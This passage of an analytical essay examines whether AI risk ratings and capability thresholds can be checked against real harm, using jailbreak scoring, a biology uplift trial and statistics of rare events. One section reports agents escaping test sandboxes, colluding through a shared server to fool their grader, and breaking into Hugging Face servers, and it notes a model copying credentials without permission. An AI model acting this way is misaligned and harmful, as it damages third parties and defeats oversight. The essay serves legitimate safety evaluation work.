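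In 2024, Bahar and Wazan tested existing schemes, including DREAD and CVSS, on 56 attacks against language models, averaging ratings from three language models. The scores varied little from one attack to another, so they were of little use for deciding which attacks to deal with first. The models were early ones by today's standards, and better raters might have found larger differences, but the schemes would still include questions that don't fit the attacks.

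OWASP, a software-security foundation, has since developed AIVSS, a scoring system for AI. The small study of AI payment agents, in which raters agreed well after practising on examples, used ten questions from AIVSS alongside those from CVSS.

OpenAI rates jailbreaks of its own models in two steps. It first checks how much forbidden behaviour the jailbreak unlocks. If there is any, it checks whether the jailbreak also makes the model less capable, since a jailbreak is less dangerous if the model's help is useless. For cyber attacks, it measures capability by running the jailbroken model on ExploitBench. This relies more on testing than on opinion, so two teams with the same jailbreak should get similar results.

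Developers and outside assessors may not find the same jailbreaks. Four outside companies looked for ways to jailbreak Astra and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with developing attacks, and then tried to block them. Its testers had an advantage, because much of their work used the model's private reasoning and the internal policies for what to block. OpenAI doesn't report whether the jailbreaks it found would have met the criteria it set for the outside companies.

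OpenAI says it is working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks. If they publish the criteria and some rated examples, outsiders could rate the same jailbreaks separately and see how often they agree.

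## Can AI risk ratings be checked against real harm?

Researchers tested CVSS scores against attacks by comparing thousands of exploited flaws with many more that had no recorded attack. A similar test of a capability threshold would need AI models that developers had rated before release, and a record of the harm each model later caused. Researchers could then check whether models above the threshold did more harm than models below it.

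The record would have to include how many people used each model and which safeguards were running, since a model with ten million users has more chances to do harm than one with a hundred. OpenAI's High level concerns added risk, so an attack counts as evidence only if the attackers would have failed or done less damage without the model. Criminals who use a chatbot, several hacking tools and a search engine probably won't leave evidence of which one made the difference.

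A rating can also lead to safeguards that prevent the harm that would confirm it. If the safeguards OpenAI adds to a High model work, no harm occurs whether the rating was correct or too high. Early repairs hide some of the link between CVSS scores and attacks in the same way, but some companies always fix flaws late, and attackers find those flaws. An AI developer can put the same safeguards on every copy of a model that it runs itself, which leaves no unprotected copies among them for comparison.

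Data on blocked requests could partly make up for the lack of data on real attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. But stricter filters block more requests even if users are no more dangerous, and OpenAI admits that its filters can interfere with harmless work. A blocked request also doesn't show whether the attack would have succeeded.

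### What would 30 models without a catastrophe prove?

Suppose developers have released 30 models above some threshold, and none has led to a catastrophe. If each release had the same chance p of causing one, the chance of no catastrophe in 30 releases would be (1 − p)^30, which is 5 percent when p is 9.5 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the record therefore can't rule out a rate of almost one catastrophe in ten releases.

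The *rule of three* is a statistical shortcut for this. After n independent cases without an event, the rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The shortcut is inaccurate when n is very small, so this table gives exact values.

| Independent cases, no catastrophe | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Testing a threshold is harder still, because it requires observing a difference in harm between the models above it and those below it. Suppose that 10 models are above the threshold and each has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while 20 models are below it and each has a 1 percent chance. This threshold would be extremely informative, but there is about a 29 percent chance (0.9^10 × 0.99^20) that none of the 30 models causes a catastrophe, and then the record would contain no evidence that the threshold works.

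AI models aren't independent cases either. A developer usually builds a new model with much of the data, training methods and safeguards of the last one, so a hidden weakness in one is likely to be in the other. Models from different developers also face the same criminals and defenders. If 30 models came from five families, and every model in a family would succeed or fail together, they would count as only five cases, and rates up to 45 percent couldn't be ruled out. New models are also more capable than old ones, so 30 harmless releases may show only that the earlier models were too weak to cause a catastrophe.

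### A randomised trial with 153 novices

Researchers can test whether a model helps people do laboratory work similar to building a biological weapon, without waiting for someone to build one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous questions turned off. The other 76 had only the internet.

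Participants had to work out, without being taught the methods, how to do five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged their samples didn't know which participants had access to AI models. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a modified virus of a kind that laboratories use as a tool. In the group with AI models, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the group without.

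So few people finished that the result is compatible with very different effects. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, by the usual formula, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 percent.

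Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It suggests that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Other results also point to a modest benefit. In the group with models, 68.8 percent grew the cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

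OpenAI's High level in biology requires "meaningful" help to novices, but Hong and colleagues point out that there is no consensus on whether 1.4 times is meaningful. Even if OpenAI had defined meaningful help in advance as at least doubling a novice's chance of success, the trial would not have settled whether these models qualified, because 2 is well within the interval.

The trial gives a reason to be careful with written tests. The researchers chose these models for their strong scores on biology benchmarks, yet access to them didn't increase the number of novices who finished. Unlike an expert, a novice often can't spot a wrong answer or ask a better question.

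These results apply only to models from mid-2025. The newest major model in the trial, GPT-5, became available about two weeks before the end, and the paper appeared six months later. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. By July 2026, SecureBio had concluded from its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol that the model could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. That is an expert judgment, and only another trial could show whether novices would now do better. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a model might also help with.

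### How had OpenAI rated the models that broke into Hugging Face?

Incidents are the closest thing to outcome data for AI ratings. In 2026, models from OpenAI and other developers escaped from their test environments, as Axios reported. The main case is a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

It began in July, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, the test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Each agent was supposedly cut off from the internet and from the others. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, so some were probably impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages on a server that supplied them with software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files,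 many about how to fool the program that scored their work. About 700 of these agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the scoring worked.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Two models took part. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest.

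In its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, dated two days before the attack on Hugging Face began, OpenAI rated the model High in cybersecurity, below Critical. OpenAI had let Sol search widely used, well-defended software for unknown flaws, in some cases for days. Sol found promising weaknesses but didn't turn any into a complete working attack.

Sol's part in the break-in doesn't clearly contradict this rating. One Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server by repeating an attack that other agents had already worked out, and its attempts to gain wider access failed. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) quotes OpenAI in August, after the break-in, still describing Sol as High and below Critical.

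The internal model is harder to judge. OpenAI had trained it to be very persistent and never intended to release it. The July system card covers Sol and two smaller models but not this one, so it contains no prediction to compare with what happened.

Several outsiders thought the break-in showed Critical ability. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, quotes Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, who thought the models met the threshold on a plain reading. He also noted the possible objection that the threshold mentions unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the agents may not have used the most severe kind. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether the models had met the threshold. A month later, OpenAI wrote in its own report that agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments",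 which is close to the threshold's wording about attacks on hardened targets.

A better objection is that the agents did this together. METR found that they reached milestones none could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. OpenAI's threshold describes what a model can do but doesn't specify how many copies are running or whether they can communicate. An assessor who tested one copy could correctly find that it falls short of Critical and still underestimate what several hundred copies would do.

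The cyber rating also didn't cover the behaviour that caused the break-in, because it measures whether a model can attack a system, not whether it will choose to. The agents chose to attack a company that nobody had asked them to attack. OpenAI had examined this tendency separately and warned in the July system card that Sol went beyond its users' intentions more often than its predecessor. In one case, Sol searched hidden files for login credentials and copied them to another machine without permission. OpenAI considered such behaviour rare, but its estimates came from simulated ChatGPT conversations and coding work, not from long hacking tests with impossible tasks.

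After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. These results are preliminary, but if instructions and software can make that much difference, a rating of a model's behaviour means little unless it specifies them.

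Even a correct rating may not lead to the right safeguards. OpenAI's policy calls for protection against misbehaving models inside the company once a model is rated High. But in February, according to Nolan, OpenAI argued that this applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not been shown to do so. After the break-in, Johnson replied that the model involved clearly could work that way.

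### Counting near misses

The break-in is a single case rather than 700 separate attacks, because the agents recruited each other through the same message board. It was also far less damaging than the severe harm that OpenAI's thresholds cover.

Smaller events happen more often, so researchers could learn from them sooner. OpenAI's report lists several from the weeks before the break-in. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated project found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online and used them to create a repository on the site. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents probing OpenAI's research network. Staff traced this to an ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it. OpenAI now says some of these signals could have led to a faster response.

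Near misses are useful only if someone notices them. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted it was not monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI has since introduced a system that checks models' written reasoning, and believes this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. A developer that starts monitoring will therefore record more incidents even if its models behave no worse, just as network sensors detect more attacks on the flaws they have rules for.

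According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to find out which models took part in an incident, which safeguards were active, and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. If developers also published each model's rating from before the incident, researchers could start to compare ratings with outcomes. They would still have to assume that near misses and catastrophes have similar causes. That assumption seems plausible for break-ins by AI agents, but less so for biological weapons, where a failed attempt may go unnoticed.

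### Turning test scores into estimates of harm

Catastrophes are too rare to count, so some researchers try to calculate their probability by breaking it into smaller parts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), a pilot study by the research organisation SaferAI and its collaborators, treats a model's capabilities as indicators of risk rather than measures of it. The researchers showed experts how models had performed on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and asked them to estimate probabilities. In the paper's example, an expert learns that a model can solve a challenge called "Unbreakable" and raises their estimate of the chance of successfully creating malware by 5 percent.

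*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) extends this approach to nine kinds of cyberattack. The method works roughly like this:

1. The researchers divide an attack into factors, such as how many targets the attackers reach and how often they succeed.
2. Experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a certain score on Cybench or on another benchmark, BountyBench. They do this in a Delphi study, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing a summary of everyone's answers. Language models playing the part of experts also give estimates.
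3. A computer draws a value for each factor from the estimates, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times to produce a range of results.

The results suggest that AI makes attacks more effective, faster and wider in reach, though the paper acknowledges that the estimates are very uncertain.

Experts who differ modestly on each factor can reach very different estimates of the harm. In this invented example, one expert thinks a model would raise each factor by a tenth, and the other thinks it would double each factor.

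| | Without AI | Cautious expert | Worried expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 200 | 220 | 400 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 5.5% | 10% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.1 million | $2 million |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$10 million** | **$13.3 million** | **$80 million** |

On every factor, one expert's estimate is less than twice the other's. But one attributes $3.3 million of extra damage to AI and the other $70 million, which is 21 times as much. Sampling each factor separately would produce mostly moderate results, because it would often combine one expert's high value with the other's low one. If the worried expert is right about one factor, and therefore probably about the others, this mixing makes the range look too narrow.

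The biology trial gives one indication of how accurate such expert estimates are. Before the results were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 percent of novices would complete the core tasks with only the internet and 27 percent with AI models. The actual figures were 6.6 percent with only the internet and 5.2 percent with AI models. The experts clearly overestimated how many people with AI would finish. Their prediction that the models would slightly more than double the success rate is still possible, because that ratio is just inside the trial's uncertainty interval.

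People can check parts of a calculation like this, which is a big advantage over a verdict such as "High". Catastrophes are too rare to test the final figure, but ordinary cyberattacks are common enough to test an estimate of how often they succeed. The 2025 paper also argues that publishing every estimate lets experts see exactly where they disagree. The cautious expert and the worried one could find out whether they disagree more about success rates or damage, then look for evidence on that factor.

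### Should developers commit to a maximum risk?

A developer with such estimates could set a *risk threshold*, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it will accept. It might promise not to release a model with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of contributing to an attack that kills 1,000 people. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observe that AI companies don't seem to use such limits and rely on capability thresholds instead.

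The argument for risk thresholds is that they state what the developer is trying to prevent. A capability threshold already contains a hidden judgment about risk. When Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold, it may have changed how much danger it would accept before adding safeguards, but outsiders can't tell from the wording by how much. If the limit were a number, they would know whether it had gone up. Other industries have made a similar change, and the 2025 paper on cyberattacks cites nuclear power, which moved from describing risks in words to estimating them in numbers.

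The main objection is that nobody knows the probabilities well enough for a limit to constrain anyone. Suppose three experts estimate the yearly chance of the attack in the example at 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The average is about 1 in 300, which exceeds the limit of 1 in 1,000, but the middle estimate is 1 in 10,000, well under it. A developer that could choose how to combine the estimates after seeing them could therefore choose whether it met the limit, much as engineers could haggle over a DREAD score. Even if it had to choose the method in advance, its decision would depend mostly on whether the most worried expert was included.

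I think this objection is right about using a risk threshold directly, as a line that a model's estimated risk must not cross. Koessler and colleagues also describe an indirect use, in which a developer uses the risk threshold to help set capability thresholds and then tests models against those. This lets experts argue about the probabilities once, in public, before anyone has a particular model to release, though the uncertainty remains.

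Developers could also commit to numerical limits on failures that happen often enough to be counted. A developer might promise that its agents will break out of their test environment in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs. By the rule of three, about 3,000 independent runs without an escape would support that claim at 95 percent confidence. The runs would have to be properly separated to count as independent. OpenAI's agents in July were supposed to be working alone, but a single shared server connected them.
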